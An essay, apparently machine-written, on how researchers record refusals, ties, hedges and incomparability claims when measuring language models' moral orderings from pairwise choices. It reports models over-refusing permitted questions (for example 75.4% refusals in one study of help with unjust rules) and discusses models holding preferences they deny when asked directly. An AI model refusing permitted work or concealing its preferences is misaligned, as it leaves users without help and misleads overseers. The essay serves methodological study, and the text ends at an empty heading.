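# Refusals, ties and incomparability claims in measuring the moral orderings of language models

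## What it means when a model does not choose between two moral options

Researchers who want to know how a language model ranks moral considerations usually ask it to compare two at a time. For example, they might ask which of two patients should get an organ, or which of two acts is worse. They repeat this over many pairs and combine the answers into an ordering. This works well when every reply picks one of the two options, but many replies do not, and the researcher then has to decide what to record.

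Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and three patients who need it. Patient A is 30 and has no children. Patient B is 55 and has two young children. Patient C is like A in every way except that C is 32. The scenario follows McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, who gave people the age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents of two patients and asked who should receive the kidney. A researcher now asks a model to choose between A and B. It might give any of these replies:

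- A choice: "Patient A, who has more years to gain."
- A refusal: "I can't decide who should receive an organ."
- A hedge: "It depends on how much weight you give to age and to family."
- A declared tie: "The two have equally strong claims."
- A claim of incomparability: "Neither has the stronger claim, and the claims aren't equal either."

The term *non-choice reply* covers every reply that does not pick A or B. Declared ties and claims of incomparability are judgments about A and B, but refusals are not. A hedge could be the beginning of a judgment or a way of avoiding one.

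Replies that choose neither option can make up a large part of the data. In the main experiment of *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered a trolley problem 1,000 times (pull a lever and one person dies, or leave it and five die). It said yes 303 times and no 207 times, and committed to neither in the other 490 replies.

### From pairs to an ordering

Three patients can be ordered by comparing each pair and counting wins. If A beats both B and C, and B beats C, then A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so the ordering is A, B, C. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used this method on eight patient profiles, which combined two ages, two drinking habits and two states of health. This gave 28 pairs, and they ranked each profile by the share of its seven comparisons that it won. When two patients differed only in age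 or only in drinking, the models mostly sided with the human majority. But the rankings showed that people tend to put age ahead of drinking, whereas many of the models put drinking ahead of age.

Researchers also have larger reasons for wanting an ordering. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that the risk from an AI system depends on its goals as well as its abilities, and they look for those goals in its answers to *forced choices*, questions it must answer with one of two options. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ask whether a model weighs moral values at all. A model can give an acceptable answer to each question without weighing anything. But if it always picks the lesser wrong, some ranking of wrongs must fit its picks, so if no ranking fits, the picks came from something else. A ranking that fits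 does not prove that the model weighs moral values, because, as they point out, a process with no moral content could also produce one.

An ordering that fits one set of answers may still predict the next set poorly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and the same set of other statements. A model with settled values should pick a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one. GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning, the most consistent of the GPT-5.4 models, met that standard in 74.3% of the tests, and without reasoning in 54.1%. Their criticism of earlier work is that a good fit to a fixed list of forced choices is easy to achieve.

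### Ties, gaps and cycles

The logic of preference starts from a single relation, *at least as good as*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry, the same logic applies whether the relation expresses a person's wishes or a claim about what is in fact better, so it suits moral comparisons well enough. If option A is at least as good as option B but B is not at least as good as A, then A ranks above B, which is called *strict preference*. If each is at least as good as the other, they are tied, which is called *indifference*. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are *incomparable*.

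*Completeness* requires that, for every pair, A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. Incomparability violates this requirement, but a refusal does not, because it leaves the researcher without a verdict, which could have been a win for A, a win for B, a tie or a gap. *Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The table shows five possible sets of verdicts on the three patients.

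| A and B | B and C | A and C | What the verdicts form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | B above C | A above C | A weak order without ties |
| Tie | B above C | A above C | A weak order with one tie |
| A above B | B above C | C above A | A preference cycle |
| Tie | Tie | A above C | No order: complete, but the ties do not chain |
| Incomparable | Incomparable | A above C | A partial order |

A *weak order* is complete and transitive, so numerical scores can represent its verdicts. For example, if A and B tie and both rank above C, scores of 2 for A and B and 1 for C reproduce every comparison.

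No scores can reproduce a *preference cycle*, since A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. Counting wins hides the cycle, because each patient wins once and the result looks like a three-way tie, even though the model never answered that any two patients were tied. Nothing about the patients favors C over A, who is the same but two years younger, yet a model could still choose C because of the order in which the question listed them. Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order of the two options changed the model's ranking or its violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 sets of comparisons. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) reports intransitive patterns in nearly every model it covers, including a recurrent cycle among self-direction, conformity and stimulation, three values from Schwartz's theory of human values.

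Ties can fail to be transitive even when there is no cycle of strict preferences. In the standard example, 1,000 cups of coffee stand in a row, each with one grain of sugar more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so each cup ties with the next, yet someone who likes coffee unsweetened clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The table's fourth row shows the same pattern on a small scale. A chooser who treats any modest difference as a tie will eventually produce such patterns.

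In a *partial order* the verdicts chain, but some pairs may stay unranked. In the last row A stands above C, while B stands in no order to either, and nothing in that is contradictory. (Logicians often reserve "partial order" for rankings without ties between different items and call the more permissive kind a preorder. Here the term covers both.)

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational chooser must have transitive preferences. The best-known argument that they must is the money pump. A collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a few cents for each swap and end up with the original stamp and less money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument needs extra assumptions, among them that there is always some sum worth paying for the next swap. Transitivity matters for measuring a model whether or not rationality requires it, because intransitive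 preferences do not form a ranking.

Philosophers also dispute whether incomparability exists. Joseph Raz's example is a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equal either, because slightly improving the legal career would not make it the better choice (philosophers call this the small improvement test). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry sets out several rival accounts. John Broome and others hold that such cases are only vague, in the way that it can be vague whether a man is bald. Ruth Chang holds that the two options are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal, so they remain comparable. The encyclopedia uses "incommensurable" for options that are neither better, worse nor equal, and "incomparable" for the narrower case where no positive relation, including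 parity, holds between them. From here on, "incomparability" has the wider sense, because a model's reply will seldom be precise enough to support the narrower one.

### Reasons for not choosing

McElfresh and colleagues drew on psychology, philosophy and economics to explain why people do not choose, and most of their reasons fit the three patients. The difference between A and C may be too small to decide on. A and B are hard to compare because A wins on age and B wins on dependents. A person may also avoid choosing because both options are bad, as is usual when comparing two moral violations. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes the lasting guilt, shame and regret that such choices can leave, and treats handing the decision to someone else as one way of coping. People facing two very good options also often avoid deciding, to manage unpleasant feelings.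 And some people do not want to "play god", whatever the options are.

These reasons have different consequences for an ordering. Near-equality supports recording a tie, or something close to one. Conflict may point to incomparability, though it may also mean that the person has not finished thinking. The wish to avoid responsibility is evidence of neither, because someone can be sure that A has the stronger claim and still not want to say so. Reluctance to choose between two bad options is also evidence of neither, because one may be clearly worse.

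McElfresh and colleagues compared a group that could answer "flip a coin" with a group that could not, and rejected the assumption that people decline to choose only when the options are equal. According to *Catalyzing decisions*, people also flip a coin to leave a choice to chance or to avoid being responsible for an unequal outcome, and they find a binding coin toss less acceptable as the stakes rise. People also do not treat rejecting both options and postponing the decision as interchangeable. In *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*, participants faced eight everyday decisions and could do either instead of choosing. Of these participants, 34.9% only ever rejected, 17.9% only ever postponed, 30.4% did both, and the remaining 16.7% always chose.

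It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Dickerson and colleagues let models answer with several of the reasons people give for not choosing: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. The models rarely picked any of these answers, although people facing the same kind of choice often declined to decide.

### The trained habit of declining

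Models can also decline to choose for a reason specific to them. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, and this habit can extend to questions it was never meant to cover. The clearest evidence comes from requests for help rather than from comparisons. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In 57.5% of cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined to help. If the habit works the same way on the kidney question, a model could carefully lay out the claims of A and B and then refuse for reasons unrelated to either patient.

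Evidence from inside the models also supports this, with some reservations. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares two directions in a model's internal activity, one that tracks whether it will refuse and one that tracks its moral judgment. It measures their cosine, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine was 0.08 on a Llama model and 0.32 on a Qwen model, both within the range expected by chance (95% of chance values fell below 0.51 and 0.42 respectively). The Qwen result depends partly on how the data are standardized. More importantly, the paper cautions that two separate directions do not prove that refusal ignores moral content altogether.

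Refusals can also change while the moral question stays the same. Of the 20 dilemmas in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), two with a veterinary theme drew refusals. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing them between two rounds of data collection. With a manually set budget for thinking before it answered, the model refused none of 480 queries about them. With thinking off or effort set to low, it refused between 471 and 479. These differences are not good evidence of a change in the model's moral view.

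Researchers cannot always tell from a reply why a model did not choose, because some replies give no reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified refusals from 16 models and found that GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models mostly refused without giving a reason, and that no model's refusals contained any hedging. A bare refusal to choose between A and B would look the same whether it came from conflict, near-equality or habit. A stated reason is better evidence but not conclusive, because a model can give a fluent explanation that played no part in the refusal. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that current AI agents cannot identify incommensurable options, though he grants that a language model can say that a choice is hard.

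### An entry for every pair

A complete ordering of *n* items needs a verdict on each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Wasson and colleagues compared violations of seven moral principles, which makes 21 pairs and 35 *triples* (sets of three items with the three comparisons among them). Each pair belongs to five triples, so a single refusal would leave five triples missing a verdict. The researcher could not test those five for transitivity without first deciding how to count the refusal.

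The kidney example shows how much that decision can change the result, even when the model's three replies stay the same. Suppose the model ranks A above C and refuses both questions that involve B. Leaving the refusals blank gives the consistent partial order in the table's last row, while recording them as ties gives the row above it, which violates transitivity. McElfresh and colleagues write every kind of indecision with the symbol for indifference, which would produce that violation here, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe undecided pairs as "preferential gaps", or missing links in the graph of preferences. A researcher might instead toss a fair coin for each refusal, which would produce a preference cycle one time in four, when the coin puts C above B and B above A.

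## Deciding which answers the model may give

Before asking a question, a researcher has to decide which answers the model may give. A model that judges patients A and B to have equal claims to a kidney can report a tie only if the question allows one. Otherwise the researcher records whatever other answer it gives. The table lists six formats for the kidney question and what each would probably record for three models: one that judges the claims equal, one that judges them incomparable, and one that tends to refuse to compare patients. An "arbitrary pick" is an answer of A or B for a reason unrelated to the strength of the patients' claims.

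| Answers allowed | Judges the claims equal | Judges them incomparable | Does not want to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Arbitrary pick | Arbitrary pick | Arbitrary pick, or a reply outside the format |
| A, B or "no preference" | "No preference" | "No preference" | "No preference", or a reply outside the format |
| A, B or "flip a coin" | "Flip a coin" | "Flip a coin" or arbitrary pick | "Flip a coin", or a reply outside the format |
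| A, B, "equal" or "cannot be compared" | "Equal" | "Cannot be compared" | "Cannot be compared", or a reply outside the format |
| Rating scale with a midpoint | Midpoint | Midpoint | Midpoint, or a reply outside the format |
| Rating scale without a midpoint | "Somewhat prefer", on an arbitrary side | "Somewhat prefer", on an arbitrary side | The same, or a reply outside the format |

### What each format can and cannot record

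With two options, all three models may produce the same data. Repeating the question gives a choice probability, the share of answers that favor A. If that share is 50%, the researcher cannot tell whether the model judged the patients equal, judged them incomparable or answered at random. The format is good at detecting slight preferences, because a model that leans toward A has no neutral answer to choose.

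Researchers have to decide what to do when a model doesn't answer in the required format. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car that can save only one of two groups. When a model refused or, more often, answered in the wrong format, they asked again, up to ten times in all. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average, but a model with an average that low could still fail often. A model that fails to give a valid choice with probability *s* on every attempt needs 1/(1 − *s*) attempts on average, so an average just under two allows *s* to be almost one half. Ten attempts would still get a choice out of that model more than 99.9% of the time, so the finished data would look complete.

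Samway and colleagues sorted the reasons that models gave in the same experiment into 16 kinds, one of which is picking at random. A model that gives this reason and then answers "A" has not judged that A should win, but the recorded choice leaves that out.

Adding "no preference" as an answer lets the model report a tie, but the phrase also covers other cases. Someone who finds two careers incomparable has no preference between them, and neither does someone who has never thought about them. A preference is also slightly different from a moral judgment, since a model could have no wish about who gets the kidney and still judge that A's claim is stronger. "Both have equally strong claims" is narrower and fits a moral question better.

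"Flip a coin" is an act, and choosing it does not always express a tie. Someone might want a coin toss for fairness even while thinking that A's claim is slightly stronger. The same problem arises with any third option that describes an act. In *Conscience conflict?*, Hota and Jokinen wrote six long dilemmas with three courses of action each, one of which was always evasive, such as delaying or concealing something. A model that picks the evasive act has chosen it over the other two, and the answer does not show how those two compare.

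"Cannot be compared" is the only answer in the table that can record incomparability, and it needs a separate option for ties beside it. Otherwise a model that judges the claims equal has to use it too. The wording matters as well. "The two claims cannot be compared" is a judgment about the patients, whereas "I cannot compare them" could be a refusal. Adding "I decline to answer" would help to keep refusals apart, which makes five answers in total. The drawback is that each extra way of not choosing gives a model that is trained to avoid hard questions another way to avoid them. (Models' use of a related option, "cannot be determined", comes up later, with the tests for consistency.)

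Rating scales also measure how strong a preference is. A scale with an odd number of points has a midpoint, which works much like "no preference", while a scale with an even number forces the model to favor one side. Researchers can also have the model rate each patient separately and then compare the ratings. This always produces a weak order, so patients A and B tie if they get the same rating, even if the model would have called them incomparable if asked to compare them directly.

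The choice between these scales affects the results. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five language models rate pairs of cover letters that differed only in cultural tone (individualist or collectivist, for example). The ratings varied more widely when the models compared the letters directly, and clustered closer to neutral when they rated each letter alone. Changing the scale between four, five and six points also shifted the ratings significantly on five of the six cultural dimensions, but the effect sizes were small, between 0.03 and 0.09. Having the model explain its reasons first produced effects of up to 0.77, though the paper uses a different statistic for that comparison.

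### A forced choice over 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues used the two-option format on a large scale. They wrote 500 outcomes as short sentences, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They presented two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, asked the model which state it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs that looked close or that involved outcomes with few comparisons so far.

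To measure transitivity, the researchers drew random triples and computed the probability of a preference cycle, which fell below 1% for the largest models. A model that answered by fair coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to a triple are cycles. The largest models' answers clearly follow some order, though the test is less demanding if few of the triples contain close calls.

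A model can have a low cycle rate without having a judgment about every pair. Suppose a model ranks patient A above C and considers B, the oldest of the three, incomparable to both. If forced to choose between patients it considers incomparable, it might favor the younger one. Its answers would then be A over C, A over B and C over B, which are transitive, although the last two express no judgment about whose claim is stronger. If a model decides all its incomparable pairs by a fixed ranking that agrees with the judgments it does have, its forced answers will contain no cycles.

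Completeness is harder to measure with this format because the model has to rank every pair. Mazeika and colleagues define completeness in the usual way, which allows ties. However, they measure decisiveness, or how confidently the model chooses on average across variations of the same comparison. Larger models were more decisive, and the researchers interpret this as a form of emerging completeness. They add that it remains unclear whether the resulting preferences are coherent or random.

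A small example shows why decisiveness is a poor stand-in. Imagine ten outcomes in two groups of five. Three models all rank every outcome in the first group above every outcome in the second, but they differ on pairs from the same group:

- The first model considers outcomes in the same group equally good, and answers "A" whichever comes first.
- The second considers them incomparable, and also always answers "A".
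- The third considers them incomparable, and always picks the one with the shorter description.

There are 45 pairs, 25 between the groups and 20 within them. Confidence is the share of answers that go to the more favored outcome, pooled over both orders. All three models have 100% confidence on the 25 pairs between groups. On the other 20, the first two models have 50%, because always answering "A" favors each outcome half the time, and the third has 100%. Averaged over all 45 pairs, confidence is 78%, 78% and 100%. Only the first model has complete preferences, yet it scores no higher than the second and lower than the third. Higher average confidence could mean that ties have become rarer, or that the model has started to resolve its ties and gaps the same way each time.

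Mazeika and colleagues conclude that when the format has no option for indifference, an indifferent model gives the same letter in both orders. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. On close pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Treating such answers as an even split also made the fitted scores better at predicting held-out choices.

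This interpretation is reasonable, and it means a forced choice can sometimes detect a tie. But if it is correct, GPT-4o's preference between the car and $3,000 is complete, yet the pair still lowers its decisiveness. The evidence also does not distinguish indifference from incomparability, because a model that found the car and the money incomparable might also fall back on a letter, and would also switch at extreme amounts. It would help to know the range of amounts over which GPT-4o falls back on a letter. If it kept answering "A" for every amount from $2,000 to $5,000, it could not be treating all of those pairs as ties unless it also considered $2,000 and $5,000 equally good.

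### Adding a midpoint to the question about lives

The most disputed result from the 500-outcome study is about the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o compare different numbers of lives in different countries, fitted a curve for how value rises with the number of lives, and calculated how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to one life in another. By this calculation, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

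Khan and colleagues suspected that the lack of a neutral answer had produced this hierarchy. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, using the same countries as the original analysis. One version of the question had a five-point scale from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B", with "no preference" in the middle, and the other omitted the midpoint. They tested every pair of 11 countries in both orders and ran each question three times, for 330 answers per scale. With the midpoint, GPT-4o answered "no preference" for every pair, so every country had the same average score of 0.50. Without it, some countries scored higher than others.

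A habit of favoring the first option cannot explain the hierarchy on the four-point scale. Each country appeared first as often as second, so a model that always answered "somewhat prefer Option A" would also have given every country 0.50. Chance could explain only small differences. Each country's average is based on 60 ratings, and if GPT-4o had picked at random between the two middle answers, about one average in twenty would have differed from 0.50 by more than 0.04.

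The experiment is limited to one model and three trials per question. It also changes more than the neutral answer, because the original study had the model choose between two letters, while Khan and colleagues used a rating scale in both conditions. They note that they averaged ratings, whereas the original study calculated exchange rates from fitted curves. The most important difference is that they only compared one life with one life, so they did not test any claim about unequal numbers, such as the claim that ten lives in one country are worth one in another.

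### Letting models flip a coin

Unlike GPT-4o on the country question, the models in the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues rarely took the neutral answer. The researchers gave them 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents, and offered three answers: choose Patient A, flip a coin, or choose Patient B. Each model went through the full set 60 times, with its earlier answers still visible in the conversation. People who had the coin-flip option used it across most of the pairs, and the difference from the models was statistically significant.

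The study also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and asked the questions without the earlier conversation. The results for eight models follow.

| Model | Use of the coin flip |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | More than any other model, but well below people |
| Gemma 3 27B | Some use, with no significant change across temperatures |
| GPT-4o | Rare at the default temperature of 1; almost always at 2, where much of its output was gibberish |
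| DeepSeek-V3 | The same as GPT-4o; without earlier conversation, always in 1 of the 14 pairs |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Never at temperature 0 or 2; without earlier conversation, always in 2 of the 14 pairs |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Never at temperature 0 or 2; without earlier conversation, always in 1 of the 14 pairs |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Never at temperature 0 or 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Never at temperature 0 or 2 |

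The high rates at temperature 2 are not good evidence of indecision, because the researchers resampled gibberish replies until they got a clear answer, and even the clear answers often came with nonsense text. Without earlier conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin in two pairs (14% of the total) where the patients differed only in drinking, so an apparent unwillingness to use that option can depend partly on what is already in the conversation. Wording also affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to choose, since their rates changed when the third option offered a reason for not choosing rather than a coin flip.

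GPT-4o therefore always took the neutral answer in one experiment and rarely took it in the other. The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Answering "no preference" reports a state of mind, while answering "flip a coin" recommends a procedure. The kidney patients also differ in ways that many people consider relevant, such as age, while the people in the country question differ only in nationality. A model that values all lives equally, or that developers have trained to avoid ranking people by nationality, should give a neutral answer to the country question but could still choose between the patients. The comparison does rule out a general tendency in GPT-4o to accept or avoid neutral answers regardless of the subject.

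Training can easily change how often a model gives a neutral answer without teaching it when people give one. Dickerson and colleagues took four smaller open models that never chose the coin flip and trained them on 3,960 decisions by human participants. Afterwards, a substantial share of the models' answers were coin flips. But more than 60% of those coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

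All the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Even a single model's behavior can vary widely, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did on the two veterinary dilemmas.

### Does a forced answer create a preference or reveal one?

Khan and colleagues argue that answers like GPT-4o's are largely products of the question format, and that researchers who treat them as stable preferences risk mistaking an effect of the format for a property of the model. On this view, GPT-4o has no preference between a Japanese and an American life until it is required to state one. Mazeika and colleagues argue instead that the model's overall pattern of choices reveals values it would deny if asked outright, which would make the neutral answer the misleading one.

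Both sides have some evidence. In favor of the first, models with no clear favorite choose the same letter regardless of which option it labels, so a researcher who presented the options in only one order would record a preference that does not exist. In favor of the second, the rankings stay similar when the question is presented differently. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted scores correlated strongly across these versions. The largest models also picked their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, where they did not have to answer with a letter.

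This evidence is weaker than it looks for the question about lives. A correlation across a long and varied list depends mostly on large differences between items, so it can stay high even when many closely ranked items swap places. Developers also have little reason to train a model to answer neutrally about a painting in a fire.

The kidney study suggests that some forced answers in an experiment can reflect real leans while others depend on the order of the options. When Dickerson and colleagues described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 36% of the pairs, GPT-4o's in 7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none. The changes occurred only in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents. The models' answers about age and drinking stayed the same, so they are more likely to reflect real leans.

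Repeating a question unchanged is a much weaker test. In the two-option version of the kidney study, Claude 3.5 Haiku went against its own majority answer in 6.19% of replies and Llama 3.3 70B in 0.24%, compared with 17.31% for people. A model can repeat an answer 60 times because it strongly prefers one patient or because it always picks the first option.

(One apparent instability in that study may be a clerical error. At temperature 1, GPT-4o always chose the lighter drinker in one pair and the patient with more dependents in another, and at temperatures 0 and 2 it always did the reverse in both. Several other models reversed on the same two pairs. If the two pairs had traded places in the records for one of the runs, the reversals would disappear.)

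Changing the order of the options and the wording of the question separates an arbitrary answer from a stable lean, but a stable lean may still be just a way of breaking ties. Suppose GPT-4o consistently picks one Japanese life over one American life when given only two options. This has at least three possible explanations. The answer could be arbitrary and depend on the details of the question. GPT-4o could value the lives equally and have a fixed way of breaking ties. Or it could value the Japanese life much more, at the ten-to-one rate, and have learned to give a neutral answer when one is available. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

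| Test | Arbitrary answer | Fixed tie-break | Hidden preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life or one life, two options, order and wording changed | Lean disappears | Lean remains | Lean remains |
| One life or one life, "no preference" allowed | "No preference" | "No preference" | "No preference" |
| One Japanese life or five American lives, two options | Five lives | Five lives | One life |
| One Japanese life or five American lives, "no preference" allowed | Five lives | Five lives | One life or "no preference" |

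The experiment by Khan and colleagues corresponds to the second row, where all three explanations predict the same answer. The result is a good reason not to take a hierarchy from forced choices at face value, but it cannot show that the hierarchy is false. The exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues calculated are relevant to the third row, and they are stronger evidence of a preference than a lean toward one option when the numbers are equal. Since those rates come from fitted curves, the most direct check would be to examine the model's actual choices between one life and five.

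The fourth row needs a control, because a model might answer "no preference" between one life and five on the principle that numbers should not decide whom to save. The researcher can test this by asking it to choose between one American life and five American lives. If the model chooses the five, but answers "no preference" when the single life is Japanese, then its neutral answer is a response to the mention of nationality and not a judgment that the two options are equally good. Each question should go in a separate conversation, because the kidney study found that earlier answers can change later ones.

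## Sorting replies into choices, ties, refusals and claims of incomparability

The researcher has to label each reply before using it to build an ordering. Six labels cover most cases: choice, refusal, hedge, tie, incomparability, and unreadable (empty, garbled or incomplete).

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) wrote an early set of rules for sorting replies in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios with two possible actions each, and matched replies to these actions. They checked first for the exact answer requested, then for common variations, and then for matches after reducing words to their stems. "A" and "I would choose option A" therefore counted as the same answer (Shi and Scherrer, 2024, *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*). They reported refusals and other invalid answers separately, but had no label for ties or claims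 of incomparability.

The researchers also tried to prevent refusals by instructing models not to start answers with "I cannot". In scenarios with an obvious right answer, some smaller models copied the phrase from the instruction, often followed by random text, and the researchers did not count these replies as refusals. In ambiguous scenarios, smaller models commonly replied with just "I cannot …", and the researchers counted these replies as refusals. The models may have been copying the instruction in both cases, so a refusal phrase is weak evidence of a refusal when the prompt contains the same phrase.

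### A sorting procedure

The following procedure keeps the kinds of non-choice reply apart:

1. Look for an explicit choice, such as "Patient A" or a bare "A". A program that searches for the letter anywhere in the text will make mistakes, because "a" is also an English word.
2. If the reply contains refusal language, read to the end. A reply that apologizes and then names a winner is a choice.
3. Sort the replies that name no winner into ties, claims of incomparability, hedges and refusals. A hedge discusses the options without reaching a verdict, whereas a refusal declines to compare them. Anything else is unreadable.
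4. Check a sample by hand and report how often two people, or a person and the program, gave the same label.

The table applies these steps to seven invented replies to the kidney question.

| Reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Patient A." | Choice of A | It names a winner |
| "I can't decide who gets an organ. Still, A has more years to gain, so A." | Choice of A | It names a winner after the refusal language |
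| "Both are terrible, but if I must, A." | Choice of A, reluctant | "Both are terrible" does not say how the options compare |
| "Their claims are equally strong, so I'll say A." | Tie | The judgment is a tie, and "A" only satisfies the format |
| "Neither has the stronger claim." | Tie or incomparability | The sentence is true in both cases |
| "I'm sorry, I can't choose. A has more years to gain, but B has two children." | Refusal or hedge | It declines to choose but discusses the patients |
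| "A or B" | Unreadable | It repeats the instruction |

The fourth reply shows that the first step can go wrong. A program that stops as soon as it finds "A" would record a win for A, although the reply describes the claims as equal. Replies that contain both a choice and a word such as "equal" or "random" therefore need a second check. Recording the reluctance in the third reply separately lets the researcher later check whether the ordering changes without the reluctant choices.

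The fifth reply needs a follow-up question, such as "Are the two claims equally strong?" Without one, the researcher should leave the reply unlabeled, because recording a tie would add a judgment that the reply doesn't contain.

### Where refusals end and hedges begin

Replies like the sixth can make up most of the data. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Johannes Himmelreich repeated an earlier trolley experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl. In March 2026 he told four OpenAI models that they knew the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and requested only a yes or no and the number of people who would die. He sorted the replies into four categories from the earlier experiment: Yes, No, Other (the reply discusses the dilemma without committing) and N/A (a refusal).

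His program looked for "yes" or "no" in the first sentence, then the last, then the whole reply. It ignored phrases such as "no easy answer" and put replies that contained both words into Other. It also converted curly apostrophes to straight ones, because 134 replies from the o3 model contained curly ones and the search would have missed phrases like "I can't" in them.

Many of GPT-4o's replies began with an apology and then discussed the dilemma at length. Himmelreich sorted them under two rules. The lenient rule, which he used for his main results, counts them as Other. The strict rule counts any reply with refusal language and no answer as a refusal. The table shows how each rule classifies the same 1,000 replies.

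| Category | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 303 | 303 |
| No | 207 | 207 |
| Other | 353 | 54 |
| Refusal | 137 | 436 |

The *refusal share* (*s*), the fraction of replies that name no winner for whatever reason, is 0.49 under both rules. But refusals in the narrow sense rise from 14% of all replies under one rule to 44% under the other. This matters a lot to a researcher who drops refusals but keeps hedges, though not to one who treats all non-choice replies the same way. Researchers can apply either rule later if they record whether each reply contains refusal language and whether it discusses the options.

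Himmelreich reviewed 344 Other replies and found at most one that committed to yes or no. (The results list 353 such replies, but the difference is too small to matter here.) Searching for choices after refusal language therefore added almost nothing for GPT-4o. It can matter for other models, because Scherrer and colleagues found that some replies with a standard disclaimer still indicated a preference.

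### How wording changes the number of refusals

Nine days after the first experiment, Himmelreich tried other wordings, collecting 100 replies from each model to each wording. He also used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge. The table shows how many of each 100 replies fell into each category under the lenient rule.

| Wording | GPT-4o, trolley: refusals | GPT-4o, trolley: Other | o3-mini, footbridge: refusals | o3, footbridge: refusals |
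|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | 48 | 86 | 55 |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 25 | 47 | 52 | 28 |
| Dilemma described in full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| "Is it morally permissible …?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-4o answered yes every time when the prompt fully described the trolley problem, and 99 times when the question was about permissibility. Himmelreich concludes that the request for advice ("Should I …?") caused the non-choice replies and that these replies are not moral judgments. The second conclusion is convincing, but the first needs a qualification, because the full description also ends with "Should I pull the lever?" and drew no refusals. The request for advice therefore can't be enough on its own to cause non-choice replies. It may cause them only when the prompt names the dilemma without describing it, and some of GPT-4o's hedges did include requests for more details of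 the scenario.

It would also be a mistake to assume that a wording without refusals uncovers the answer that the refusals were hiding. Himmelreich tried "Should you pull the lever?" as well. GPT-4o refused none of these questions, but it said no 59 times and yes only 38 times. Three wordings almost free of non-choice replies thus gave 100, 99 and 38 yeses. (Permissibility is a different question in any case, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.)

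GPT-4o's refusal share also varied by date. On the original wording, it was 49% on March 5 and 69% on March 14, although OpenAI's interface reported the same model version. Within the first session, the share of yeses hardly changed. If a researcher asks about patients A and B one week and about B and C the next, a difference in refusals between the pairs may have nothing to do with the patients. Asking about all the pairs in random order within one session avoids this.

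### Checking the labels

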